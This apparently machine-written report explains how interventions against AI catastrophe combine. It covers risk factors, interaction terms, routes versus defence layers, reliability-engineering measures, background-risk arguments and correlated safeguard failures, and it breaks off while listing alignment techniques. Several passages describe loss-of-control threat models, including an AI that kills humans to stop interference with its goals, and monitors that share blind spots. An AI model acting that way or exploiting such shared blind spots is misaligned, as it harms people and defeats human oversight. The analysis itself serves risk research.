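# How AI risk interventions interact: complements, substitutes and the double counting of impact

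## What it means for two interventions to interact

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. A system might pursue goals its makers never intended and escape their control, or people might use one to build weapons or attack infrastructure. Companies, governments, research groups and charitable funders try to make such outcomes less likely. Some do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Others test models before release, guard them against theft, write laws, or fund the other work. An intervention is any deliberate action meant to reduce a risk or a condition that makes the risk worse.

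We can't simply add up separate estimates of how much risk each intervention would remove. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little good if thieves can copy the model and strip the refusals out, so the training reduces risk more when security is good. Two tests that catch the same flaws are barely more useful than one. And if a charity and its funder both report the same success, a reader who adds their reports together will count it twice.

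### Risk factors and security factors

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. People usually sort these risks by cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord proposed also asking how much the total risk would fall if some condition of the world were absent. A condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe is a risk factor, whether or not it could cause one by itself, and a condition that lowers the probability is a security factor. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines both terms the same way.

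Ord's standard example is war between great powers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he guessed that ruling out such a war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total risk at one in six, the war accounts for about 1.7 percentage points. That is far more than he attributes to asteroids, although an asteroid could wipe out humanity directly and a war probably would not. Ord offers these figures as guesses. He also thinks promoting the concept is dangerous, because people can describe nearly any good cause, such as better education, as a security factor, and may drift from neglected work on specific risks into work that everyone already supports.

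For AI, competitive pressure is the obvious candidate for a factor that raises risk indirectly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that a firm which delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. A firm that skips a test to avoid that loss might release a system that kills people. Weak oversight is another candidate. The report also points out that the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. Poor information security is a third, since whoever steals a model gets its abilities without its developer's safeguards. Ord, in conversation with Andy Fitch, added mass unemployment, which could strain politics enough to leave countries worse at handling everything else.

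A factor differs from a route, which is one way a catastrophe could come about, such as an AI system seizing control or a terrorist group using a model to engineer a pathogen. One factor can affect several routes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) shows this for proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many actors. Proliferation gives more people the means to misuse AI. It also lets more actors do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder to arrange and so raises the risk of losing control. Two interventions that seem unrelated, such as a security standard and a treaty, may therefore act on the same factor.

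The distinction between a risk and a risk factor is not sharp, and papers draw it differently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists racing and proliferation separately from the catastrophes they make more likely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including "competitive dynamics". The experts' ratings put it among the five most severe, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. Yet under the definition the experts used, competition raises the risk that developers release unsafe systems, which makes it a risk factor in Ord's sense. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, also classifies governance failure (inadequate regulation and oversight) as a risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives competition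 its own schematic score alongside misalignment and misuse, but notes that these pathways are neither mutually exclusive nor independent.

A more principled objection is that there is no real line between risks and risk factors. If war makes a fatal pandemic likelier, then by the rules of probability a fatal pandemic is also evidence of war, and the probabilities alone don't determine which is the risk and which is the factor. Order in time doesn't help much either. If a pandemic ruined most of civilisation and a war then ended it, the war would count as the risk only because it came last.

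This objection seems largely right about the labels, but it does little to weaken Ord's method, which needs only a condition that one can imagine away. The method works equally well for a disease, a war or a shortage of inspectors. But the objection does mean that the resulting figures can't be treated as separate shares of a total. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and those 18 figures add up to at least 180%. This is consistent because one disaster can fall under several headings (an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two, as the study concedes), so the sum is not a probability. Ord made the same point about his factors to 80,000 Hours: their shares of the total overlap, so eliminating one removes some of the risk that eliminating the next would have removed.

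### The interaction term

We can measure this kind of overlap between two interventions, A and B, exactly from the risk of catastrophe in four cases, with neither intervention, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical risk of catastrophe | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 20% | 14% |
| **With A** | 12% | 8.4% |

A alone takes the risk from 20% to 12%, a reduction of 8 percentage points. B alone takes it to 14%, a reduction of 6. The two separate reductions sum to 14 points, but the two interventions together bring the risk down to 8.4%, which is a reduction of only 11.6. The interaction term is the joint reduction minus the sum of the separate ones:

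11.6 − (8 + 6) = −2.4 points.

Two interventions are substitutes if their interaction term is negative, which means each reduces risk by less when the other is in place. They are complements if the term is positive, which means each reduces risk by more. If the joint risk in the table had been 4%, the joint reduction would have been 16 points and the interaction term would have been +2, so A and B would have been complements.

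The term "substitutes" can mislead because in ordinary speech it suggests that doing both is a waste. B still lowers the risk from 12% to 8.4% once A is in place. For a risk this large, that reduction of 3.6 percentage points could easily be worth B's cost.

Epidemiologists have used the same calculation for decades, but with the sign reversed because they measure risk rather than reductions in risk. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* defines their "interaction contrast" as the risk with both factors present, minus the risk with each alone, plus the risk with neither. For the table, this gives 8.4 − 12 − 14 + 20 = 2.4.

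When two risk factors make each other worse, their remedies make each other less necessary. Suppose that A removes competitive pressure and B removes poor information security. In the table, the risk is 8.4% with neither factor present. Poor security alone adds 3.6 points and competitive pressure alone adds 5.6, a total of 9.2, but both together add 11.6. Smoking and asbestos are a familiar medical example. Their combined effect on lung cancer exceeds the sum of their separate effects, so, as *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes, reducing either one also reduces the risk attributable to the other. The fact that two dangers make each other worse is therefore a good reason to tackle at least one of them, but the case for the second remedy is weaker once the first is in place.

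### Why the scale matters

If we compare the same four numbers as ratios, A and B do not interact. A alone leaves 0.6 of the original risk and B alone leaves 0.7. Together they leave 8.4 out of 20, or 0.42, which is exactly 0.6 × 0.7. Each intervention cuts the risk by the same proportion whether or not the other is present.

Neither calculation contains a mistake. If the baseline risk is r, if A leaves a fraction a of it and B a fraction b, and if the fractions multiply, then the interaction term in percentage points is

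−r(1 − a)(1 − b),

which here is −20 × 0.4 × 0.3 = −2.4. The expression is negative whenever both interventions do any good. Two measures that each cut the risk by a fixed proportion are therefore always substitutes in percentage points, simply because the second has less risk left to work on.

Changing the joint risk in the table shows how far the two scales can part:

- At 6%, the reductions add perfectly in points, but the remaining fraction is 0.30 against a predicted 0.42, so A and B look like complements on the ratio scale.
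- At 7%, they are substitutes in points and complements in ratios.
- Below 6% or above 8.4%, both scales give the same verdict.

When two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale (differences), the multiplicative scale (ratios) or both, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders in children, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale. A claim that two safety measures "reinforce each other" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

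From here on, this report measures risk reduction in percentage points unless it names another unit, because decision-makers care about the probability of catastrophe. A measure that halves the risk removes 10 points from a hypothetical risk of 20% but only 1 point from a risk of 2%, so the first reduction is worth ten times as much. Public health has settled on the same convention for much the same reason. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* describes the additive scale as more relevant for prevention because it better guides how treatments are allocated. Ratios are still useful for describing mechanisms. *Annual Research Review* treats them as the better scale where causes act in successive stages, and successive layers of defence against an AI catastrophe have that structure. An analyst can model a system in ratios and then value the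 result in points.

### Three errors that look alike

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, so it depends on what everyone else does. In the table, A's counterfactual impact is 8 points if B never happens and 5.6 if B happens anyway. Double counting means adding up impact claims that include the same risk reduction more than once. If A's backers claim 8 points and B's backers claim 6, their total of 14 counts 2.4 points twice.

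That example is only one of the ways in which a total can go wrong, and people tend to run three different errors together.

**Adding effects that interact** is an error about the interventions themselves, so it can occur even when only one party claims credit. A single government that runs both A and B makes this error if it adds their separate effects and expects 14 points, when together they deliver 11.6. With complements, adding gives too low a total, which can make a good package look poor.

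**Adding claims by several actors** can double count impact even when there is only one intervention. Suppose, again hypothetically, that A is a safety technique that a foundation funded, a laboratory developed and a regulator made compulsory, and that it would have had no effect if any of the three had stayed out. Each can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 8 points. Their claims sum to 24 points, more than the entire 20% risk that there was to remove. All three have judged A's effect correctly, and the only problem is how to divide the credit. Sharing rules such as the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join, deal with this problem without changing the estimate of A's effect.

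**Assuming that defences fail independently** is a mistake in estimating the joint risk itself, often made by people who have learned not to add effects and multiply them instead. Suppose A stops 40% of would-be catastrophes and B stops 30%. Multiplying gives the table's 8.4%, but this is correct only if B works as well against the cases that get past A as it does in general. If B stops only cases that A would have stopped anyway, the joint risk is 12%, the same as with A alone.

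Ord doubts that "double catastrophes" matter much, because two independent events that each have a one in a hundred chance of happening coincide only once in ten thousand times. He allows that correlation between them would change the answer. For safety techniques, correlation may be what matters most. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which each technique has a 10% chance of failing and all of them fail in exactly the same circumstances. The chance that everything fails is then 10%, however many techniques a developer uses. With three independent techniques, it would be 0.1%.

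## How the arrangement of risks and defences decides the interaction

Whether two interventions are complements or substitutes depends largely on where they act. They are complements if they act on separate, independent routes to catastrophe, and substitutes if they act on successive layers of defence along the same route and those layers fail independently. Both results follow from simple algebra, so an analyst who knows where two interventions act can often predict the sign of the interaction term before measuring anything.

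### Separate routes

Suppose that AI could cause a catastrophe in two ways: a system might escape human control, or terrorists might use a model to engineer a pathogen. Give these routes hypothetical probabilities of 30% and 20%, each meaning the chance that the route would end in catastrophe if the other were closed. Humanity has to get past both. If the routes are independent, its chance of doing so is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, and the total risk is 44%. For any number of independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

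chance of avoiding catastrophe = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Closing the loss-of-control route alone cuts the risk from 44% to 20%, a reduction of 24 points, even though the route's own probability was 30%. Closing the pathogen route alone cuts the risk to 30%, a reduction of 14 points. Closing both removes all 44 points. The separate reductions sum to only 38, so the interaction term is +6.

Those 6 points are the cases in which both routes would have ended in catastrophe (0.3 × 0.2). Closing only one route doesn't prevent catastrophe in these cases, because the other is still open. Closing a route is therefore worth more when the other routes are less likely to end in catastrophe. If the pathogen route had a probability of 5% instead of 20%, closing the loss-of-control route would save 28.5 points.

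Most interventions only narrow a route. If one takes x off p₁ and another takes y off p₂, the joint reduction in risk is

x(1 − p₂) + y(1 − p₁) + xy.

The first two terms are what the interventions achieve separately, so the interaction term is xy, which is positive whenever both interventions help. If there are further routes, we multiply xy by the chance of surviving all of them.

Refusal training and security against theft are complements because a terrorist could get enough help from either a developer's own service or a stolen copy of the model.

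The result depends on the two catastrophes being independent. If the world could never be heading for both, their probabilities would add to 50%. Preventing either one would then lower the total risk by its full probability, and the interventions would not interact.

### Successive layers

Now take the pathogen route alone and suppose someone is certain to attempt an attack. The model's refusals fail to stop the attacker 50% of the time, and public health defences fail to contain the outbreak 40% of the time. Both must fail for a catastrophe to happen, so the hypothetical risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

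Halving the failure probability of the refusals cuts the risk from 20% to 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%, and halving that of the health defences also cuts it to 10%. Each improvement saves 10 points, but the two together leave a risk of 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%, so they save 15 points rather than 20. The interaction term is −5 points. In 5% of cases, either improvement alone would have stopped the catastrophe, and adding the two savings counts those cases twice.

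If two layers fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂, and interventions take x and y off them, the joint reduction is

x·f₂ + y·f₁ − xy.

The interaction term is therefore −xy, which has the same form as the term for routes but the opposite sign. The table in the previous section, where two measures left 0.6 and 0.7 of a 20% risk, has this layered structure.

A layer of defence is worth most when the other layers are weak, because it then has more failures to catch. By contrast, blocking one route to catastrophe is worth most when the other routes are already well defended. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether progress elsewhere makes their own work more or less valuable. For example, better public health makes AI refusals of pathogen requests less valuable, because fewer outbreaks get past the health defences. But it makes work on loss of control slightly more valuable, because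 humanity is more likely to be around to benefit.

### The same result in reliability engineering

Engineers reached these rules by asking which parts of a machine matter most. A series system fails if any component fails, and a parallel system works as long as one component works. If "working" means avoiding catastrophe, the independent routes to catastrophe form a series system and the layers of defence on each route form a parallel system.

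The mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed the basic measure of a component's importance in 1969. Rausand explains in the lecture slides *Component Importance* that a component's Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the system's reliability rises as the component's reliability rises. It equals the system's reliability when the component is certain to work minus the system's reliability when the component is certain to fail. It is also the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the rest of the system is in a state where whether the system works depends on this component.

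In the example with a 30% loss-of-control route and a 20% pathogen route, the loss-of-control route has an importance of 0.8, because closing it matters only if the pathogen route does not end in catastrophe. Closing it therefore lowers total risk by 0.8 × 30, or 24 points. In the example with two layers, the importance of the refusals is 0.4, the chance that the health defences fail, and the importance of the health defences is 0.5, the chance that the refusals fail. Halving the refusals' failure probability lowers total risk by 0.4 × 25 points, and halving that of the health defences lowers it by 0.5 × 20 points, which is 10 points in each case.

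Birnbaum's measure varies one component while the others stay fixed. Hong and Lie (1993), in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network*, extended it to pairs. They were studying networks in which a signal must get from a source to a terminal, and they wanted to know how two links interact. Their joint reliability importance (JRI) compares four cases:

JRI = R(both work) − R(only the first works) − R(only the second works) + R(neither works),

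where R is the reliability of the whole system in each case. This is the same calculation as the epidemiologists' interaction contrast, applied to reliability. In a series system of two components it gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In a parallel system it gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Multiplying by the two improvements x and y gives the interaction terms derived above, xy for routes and −xy for layers. With independent components this multiplication is exact for improvements of any size, because the reliability of the system is a linear function of each component's reliability.

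The words "complements" and "substitutes" have the same meaning here. According to Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, Hagstrom defined two components as reliability complements if their JRI is non-negative and as reliability substitutes if it is non-positive. (A pair with a JRI of exactly zero counts as both under that definition.)

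These calculations assume that components fail independently. Rausand warns that the derivative form of Birnbaum's measure cannot be used when one cause can disable several components, and Eryilmaz and colleagues suspect that engineers often assume independence for mathematical convenience. The same caution applies to assuming that AI safety measures fail independently.

### Two routes with two layers each

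Real defences combine both structures. Dewan and Jain, in *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, derived the JRI for every pair of components in a mixed system. It is non-negative unless both components belong to the same parallel group. For AI risk, this means two interventions are substitutes if they strengthen different layers on the same route, and complements if they strengthen layers on different routes.

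We can build such a system from the numbers already used. Suppose alignment training fails 60% of the time and monitoring fails to catch the resulting problem 50% of the time, so the loss-of-control route again carries a 30% risk. On the pathogen route, refusals fail 50% of the time and health defences 40% of the time, so the risk is again 20%. The total risk is still 44%. Each intervention halves the failure probability of one layer. Alone, it lowers the total risk by 12 percentage points if it acts on the loss-of-control route and by 7 if it acts on the pathogen route.

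| Hypothetical pair of interventions | Sum of separate reductions (points) | Joint reduction (points) | Interaction term (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and monitoring | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| Refusals and health defences | 14 | 10.5 | −3.5 |
| One layer on each route | 19 | 20.5 | +1.5 |

The signs match the general result, and the positive term is much smaller than either negative term. Better training prevents a catastrophe only when monitoring would have failed, and better refusals prevent one only when the health defences would have failed. Dewan and Jain's formula for components on different routes therefore multiplies the interaction by the failure probabilities of the remaining layers, here 0.5 × 0.4. As those layers get stronger, the complementarity shrinks towards zero. The formula for two layers on the same route has no such factor unless the route has a third layer.

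Some interventions, such as removing a shared risk factor, act on both routes at once. Suppose stricter oversight halves the failure probabilities of both training and refusals. Oversight alone saves 20.5 points and better monitoring alone saves 12, but together they save only 27.25, so the interaction term is −5.25. The term is negative because oversight and monitoring are substitutes where they protect the same route, and in this example that effect is far larger than their complementarity across different routes.

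With three or more interventions, pairwise interactions are not enough to give the combined effect. Suppose a hypothetical route to catastrophe has three layers that each fail half the time, for a risk of 12.5%. Halving one layer's failure probability lowers the risk by 6.25 points, so the three separate reductions sum to 18.75. Each pair of improvements has an interaction term of about −3.1, and subtracting all three overlaps leaves 9.4 points. But improving all three layers actually lowers the risk by 10.9 points. The pairwise corrections subtract too much because some catastrophes would be prevented by any one of the improvements, and these fall in all three overlaps. Dewan and Jain's formula for three components in one parallel group has a positive sign, which restores the missing 1.6 points. A large portfolio has many such higher-order terms, so it is usually simpler to compute the risk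 with everything in place than to correct the sum of separate effects.

### Which layer to strengthen

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), applied the rule for layers to extinction risks of every kind. They distinguish three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from reaching a global scale, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. A risk causes extinction only by getting past all three, so its probability is

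p = c · g · e,

where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

They argue that we should compare relative changes in these factors, not absolute ones. Suppose c is 10%, g is 50% and e is 20%, so that p is 1%. Taking 5 percentage points off c halves p to 0.5%, while taking 5 points off e lowers it to 0.75% and taking 5 points off g lowers it only to 0.9%. But halving any of the three factors halves p. They advise asking which factor the available resources could halve the most times.

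This differs in emphasis from a rule that Rausand draws from Birnbaum's measure, which is to improve the most reliable component of a parallel system. The rule is correct per percentage point of improvement, and in the example it means improving prevention, the layer that fails least often. But a percentage point may take more effort to gain in one layer than in another. Halving a failure probability from 10% to 5% may be as difficult as halving another from 50% to 25%. Birnbaum's measure gives the benefit of a small improvement but not its cost, so it can't determine where to spend money.

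Halving a factor can also be unusually hard when it is close to 100%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, which is very likely to cause a global catastrophe if it hits. This puts g near 1, and little can be done to lower it between impact and global damage. They would spend on detecting and deflecting asteroids, and on securing food supplies for the survivors. When each layer has a decent chance of stopping the risk, they recommend spending on all three once the budget is large enough, because cheap improvements to any one layer run out and another layer then offers more for the same money.

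That advice can hold even when the layers are substitutes in percentage points, because halving c halves p whatever the values of g and e.

One of their examples is an AI system that learns rapidly and unexpectedly, then kills humans to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system might do so much damage in one step that there would be few chances to respond. It would also be an adversary able to anticipate survivors' plans, which weakens shelters and food stores as a defence. If both points are right, g and e are close to 1 for this route and hard to halve, which is an argument for concentrating money on prevention rather than spreading it across all three layers. Misuse of AI to make a pathogen looks different, because an outbreak spreads in many small steps and early detection or isolation can interrupt it.

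The formula doesn't require independence, because g and e are conditional probabilities. But anyone who halves c and leaves g and e unchanged is assuming it. If a preventive measure halves c by stopping only the least capable attackers, the remaining attacks are more likely to become global, so g rises and p falls by less than half. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers. They give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which might delay research on a treatment that would have kept the disease from killing everyone, but might also make terrorism harder.

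### Risk in later periods

The rule for routes also applies across time. Humanity has to survive both this century and the next, so each century's risk acts as a separate route. If the 30% and 20% are the risks of extinction in two successive centuries, eliminating the 30% risk raises the chance of surviving both by 24 points. If the next century were safe, the gain would be 30 points. Making this century safer and making later centuries safer are therefore complements.

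In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) uses this structure to challenge claims that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Nick Bostrom had estimated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. Thorstad points out that most of those lives depend on humanity surviving very many centuries. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving the full billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

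We can calculate how much later risk matters by switching from percentage points to the expected number of centuries that humanity survives. If every later century has a risk of r, getting through this one is worth 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Taking x off this century's risk therefore adds x/r centuries. This century's own risk drops out of the expression, just as a component's own reliability drops out of its Birnbaum importance. Hypothetically, if an intervention removes one percentage point of risk this century, it adds:

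- 5 years to the expected future if later centuries each have a 20% risk
- 100 years if they each have a 1% risk
- 1,000 years if they each have a 0.1% risk

Thorstad applies a formula of this kind to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. Under one of their three models, which left out every other threat to humanity, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme reduces biological risk only this century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, it rises further, to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year.

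The level of background risk accounts for most of this effect. If the total risk is 1% per century and the programme works in every century, the cost stays at $18 to $50. Increasing the total risk from 1% to 20% per century raises the cost about 400-fold if the programme works in every century, and about 20-fold if it works only in ours.

This leads to what Thorstad calls a dialectical flip. Advocates of work on existential risk tend to argue that the risk is high, and sceptics tend to argue that it is low. Yet if the risk stays high in every period, preventing one catastrophe mostly delays catastrophe until the next one, so the advocates' argument may support the sceptics' case. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* finds that pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it across a range of assumptions. The main way to avoid this conclusion is the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which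 risk is high now but will soon fall by orders of magnitude and stay low. Thorstad doubts that hypothesis, and also allows that when background risk is low, the remaining risk may be harder to reduce.

Thorstad's arithmetic seems right, but the conclusion depends heavily on how we treat uncertainty about r. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that even a constant risk might be far below 0.1% a year. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put a very high or a very low probability on humanity surviving a billion years. Because the value of getting through this century is 1/r, most of the expected value comes from the possibilities where r is low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that later risk is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. Using the average risk, about 18%, gives an expected future of between five and six centuries.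 Averaging the expected length of the future in each case instead gives more than 100 centuries, nearly all of it from the low-risk case. So someone who thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false can still place great value on reducing risk now. Whether a decision should depend so heavily on one optimistic possibility is a separate and harder question.

If two interventions against AI risk both reduce only this century's risk, later risk multiplies the value of each by the same 1/r, so the dispute doesn't affect their ranking. It affects the ranking only if one of them also makes later centuries safer, or if the alternative is something like a global health charity, whose benefits depend much less on the distant future.

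### When simple addition is close enough

Complementarity between routes can be too small to be worth considering, as Vasco Grilo pointed out on the EA Forum in an exchange with the philosopher Adam Elga. Elga and two colleagues had studied how people divide a budget among several catastrophic risks.

In one of Elga's examples, humanity faces two catastrophes with survival chances of 4% and 40%, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% brings this to 3.2%, while raising the 4% to 9% brings it to 3.6%. The 5-point improvement helps more than the 40-point one because each point added to one survival chance raises the overall chance in proportion to the other.

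Grilo objected that the risks humanity faces are much lower than that. He puts the chance of surviving near-term extinction risks at close to 100%. If neither of two risks is above 10%, the weights (1 − p₁) and (1 − p₂) in the formula for routes are both close to 1. For modest amounts of money, the cross-term xy is also negligible. The joint reduction is then roughly x + y, the sum of the reductions in the separate risks.

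Elga's reply kept the weights in the calculation. If the survival chances are 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the 90% raises overall survival 10% more than an equal improvement to the 99%. If the lower chance is 80%, it raises overall survival about 24% more. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when both survival chances are above 90%, and noted that Ord makes the same observation in an appendix to *The Precipice*. That left little to dispute about the mathematics, and the remaining question was how large the risks are.

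We can test Grilo's approximation by comparing the sum of the separate savings from closing each of two equal routes with the saving from closing both:

| Hypothetical risk on each route | Sum of separate reductions (points) | Joint reduction (points) | Shortfall from adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 33% |
| 20% | 32 | 36 | 11% |
| 10% | 18 | 19 | 5% |
| 1% | 1.98 | 1.99 | 0.5% |

If the risk is 10% or less, the error is much smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk. Even at Ord's guess of one in six for all existential risks together, removing every other risk would raise the value of closing any one independent route by at most 20%.

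However, the total risk has to be small too, not just each separate risk. With 20 independent routes of 5% each, the total risk is 64%. Closing one route then saves 1.9 points instead of 5, and the 20 separate savings add up to only 38 points. The same happens over time. A risk of 1% per century looks negligible beside Elga's examples, but over hundreds of centuries it leaves little chance of survival. This is why cross-terms that Grilo could ignore dominate Thorstad's calculation.

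With layers, however, adding the separate savings overstates the total by the same proportion even when the risk is small. Halving the failure probabilities of two layers on one route removes three quarters of that route's risk, but the separate savings add up to all of it. If the risk is 20%, the sum is 20 percentage points and the true reduction is 15. If the risk is 0.2%, the figures are 0.2 and 0.15, so the sum is a third too high in both cases. The size of the error depends on the proportion of a layer's failures that each intervention eliminates. If each cuts its layer's failure probability by only a twentieth, the two savings on a 20% risk sum to 2 points and the true reduction is 1.95.

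An evaluator can therefore add the effects of two small research grants with little error, even if both concern the same route, as long as the layers they strengthen fail independently. Adding is much less reliable for a law or technique that would eliminate half of a layer's failures. In that case, the evaluator needs to know what other defences cover the same route, even if the overall risk is small.

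## Shared causes and correlated failures

The rules for routes and layers hold only if outcomes on different routes or layers are independent of one another. But a single risk factor can affect several routes, and several safeguards can fail for the same reason, as when two monitors with similar training miss the same attack. This dependence changes the combined effect of interventions, and usually matters far more for layers than for routes.

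### One cause behind two routes

In a hypothetical world, there is a 50% chance that developers will race each other to release powerful AI. The loss-of-control route and the pathogen route each carry a 20% risk if developers race and a 5% risk if they don't. Once we know whether developers race, the two routes are independent.

The total risk is 36% with a race (1 − 0.8²) and 9.75% without one (1 − 0.95²), which averages to 22.9%. An intervention that is certain to prevent the race therefore reduces the total risk by 13.1 percentage points.

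An analyst who studies each route separately and adds the savings will overstate the benefit of preventing the race. Each route carries an average risk of 12.5%, and preventing the race lowers this to 5%, so the two savings of 7.5 points add up to 15. This total is 1.9 points too high because it double counts the cases in which both routes would have ended in catastrophe and preventing the race averts both. The mistake is easy to make if a biosecurity team and an alignment team each report what a treaty against racing would do for their own problem.

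Suppose now that a treaty and a liability law each have an independent 50% chance of preventing the race. Either one alone saves 6.6 points on average. Together they have a 75% chance of preventing the race, so they save 9.8 points rather than 13.1, and the interaction term is −3.3. They save less because in a quarter of cases both would have worked, so one of them was unnecessary. If the chances of success are q₁ and q₂ and preventing the race is worth D points, the interaction term is −q₁q₂D.

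That result holds only if either intervention is enough by itself and their successes are independent. If the treaty could work only with new verification technology, and each had a 50% chance of arriving, then either one alone would save nothing and the two together would save 3.3 points. The interaction term would be +3.3, making them complements. If the treaty and the law both depend on the same government staying in office, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the pair saves only 6.6 points, no more than one of them alone.

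The shared cause has little effect on the total risk from the two routes. Treating them as independent, with a 12.5% risk each, gives a total of 23.4%, slightly above the true 22.9%. Assuming independence is more dangerous for layers because it understates the risk. If two layers each fail 20% of the time in a race and 5% of the time otherwise, they fail together in 2.1% of cases, but multiplying their average failure rates gives 1.6%, which is about a quarter too low.

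### Layers that fail together

The correlation between two layers' failures, written ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail together 3.7% of the time. The second layer then fails in 37% of the cases where the first has failed, instead of 10%.

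The same correlation raises the chance that both layers fail by a larger factor when the layers are more reliable. If each layer fails in 1% of cases, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases when failures are independent and in about 31 in 10,000 when the correlation is 0.3. A developer with very good safeguards therefore has more reason to worry about correlation than one with mediocre safeguards.

Nuclear engineers have long had to deal with this, because reactors rely on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure or debris in the water, disables several duplicates. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction β of each component's failures to shared causes that disable the whole group and treats the rest as independent. For two components and a small p,

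chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nuclear industry now mostly uses more flexible models. In the alpha-factor model, a shared cause may disable some components and spare others, and analysts estimate what fraction of failure events disable two components, three components and so on. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, about 1.1% of failure events disable both. If each pump failed once in 1,000 attempts, independent failures would disable both once in a million attempts, but shared causes would raise that to about 22 in a million. When the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris, 3.5% of failure events disable both pumps.

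These estimates rest on decades of records, but they are getting harder to make. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in the American database for 1997 to 2001 and only 13 for 2017 to 2020. AI developers have no comparable records, so a β for AI safeguards is currently a guess.

The model is still useful for working out the effects of a shared weakness. Suppose two hypothetical safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared blind spot. Both fail together 3.5% of the time. Adding a third safeguard with the same blind spot lowers this only to about 3.0%, and adding more like it can never bring the rate below 3%. Removing the blind spot from one of the two original safeguards lowers the rate to 0.7%, and removing it from both lowers it to 0.5%. Either fix alone lowers the rate by 2.8 points, but the two together lower it by only 3.0, so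 the interaction term is −2.6. The first fix therefore helps far more than adding a third safeguard would, but the second fix lowers the rate by only another 0.2 points.

### Seven alignment techniques and their weak points

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai look for shared weaknesses of this kind in methods for making AI systems safe through training or design. They compare seven:

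- **Human feedback** (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback** (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with an AI system's, given according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate** has AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewards the winner.
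- **Representation engineering** finds the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty, and alters it.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

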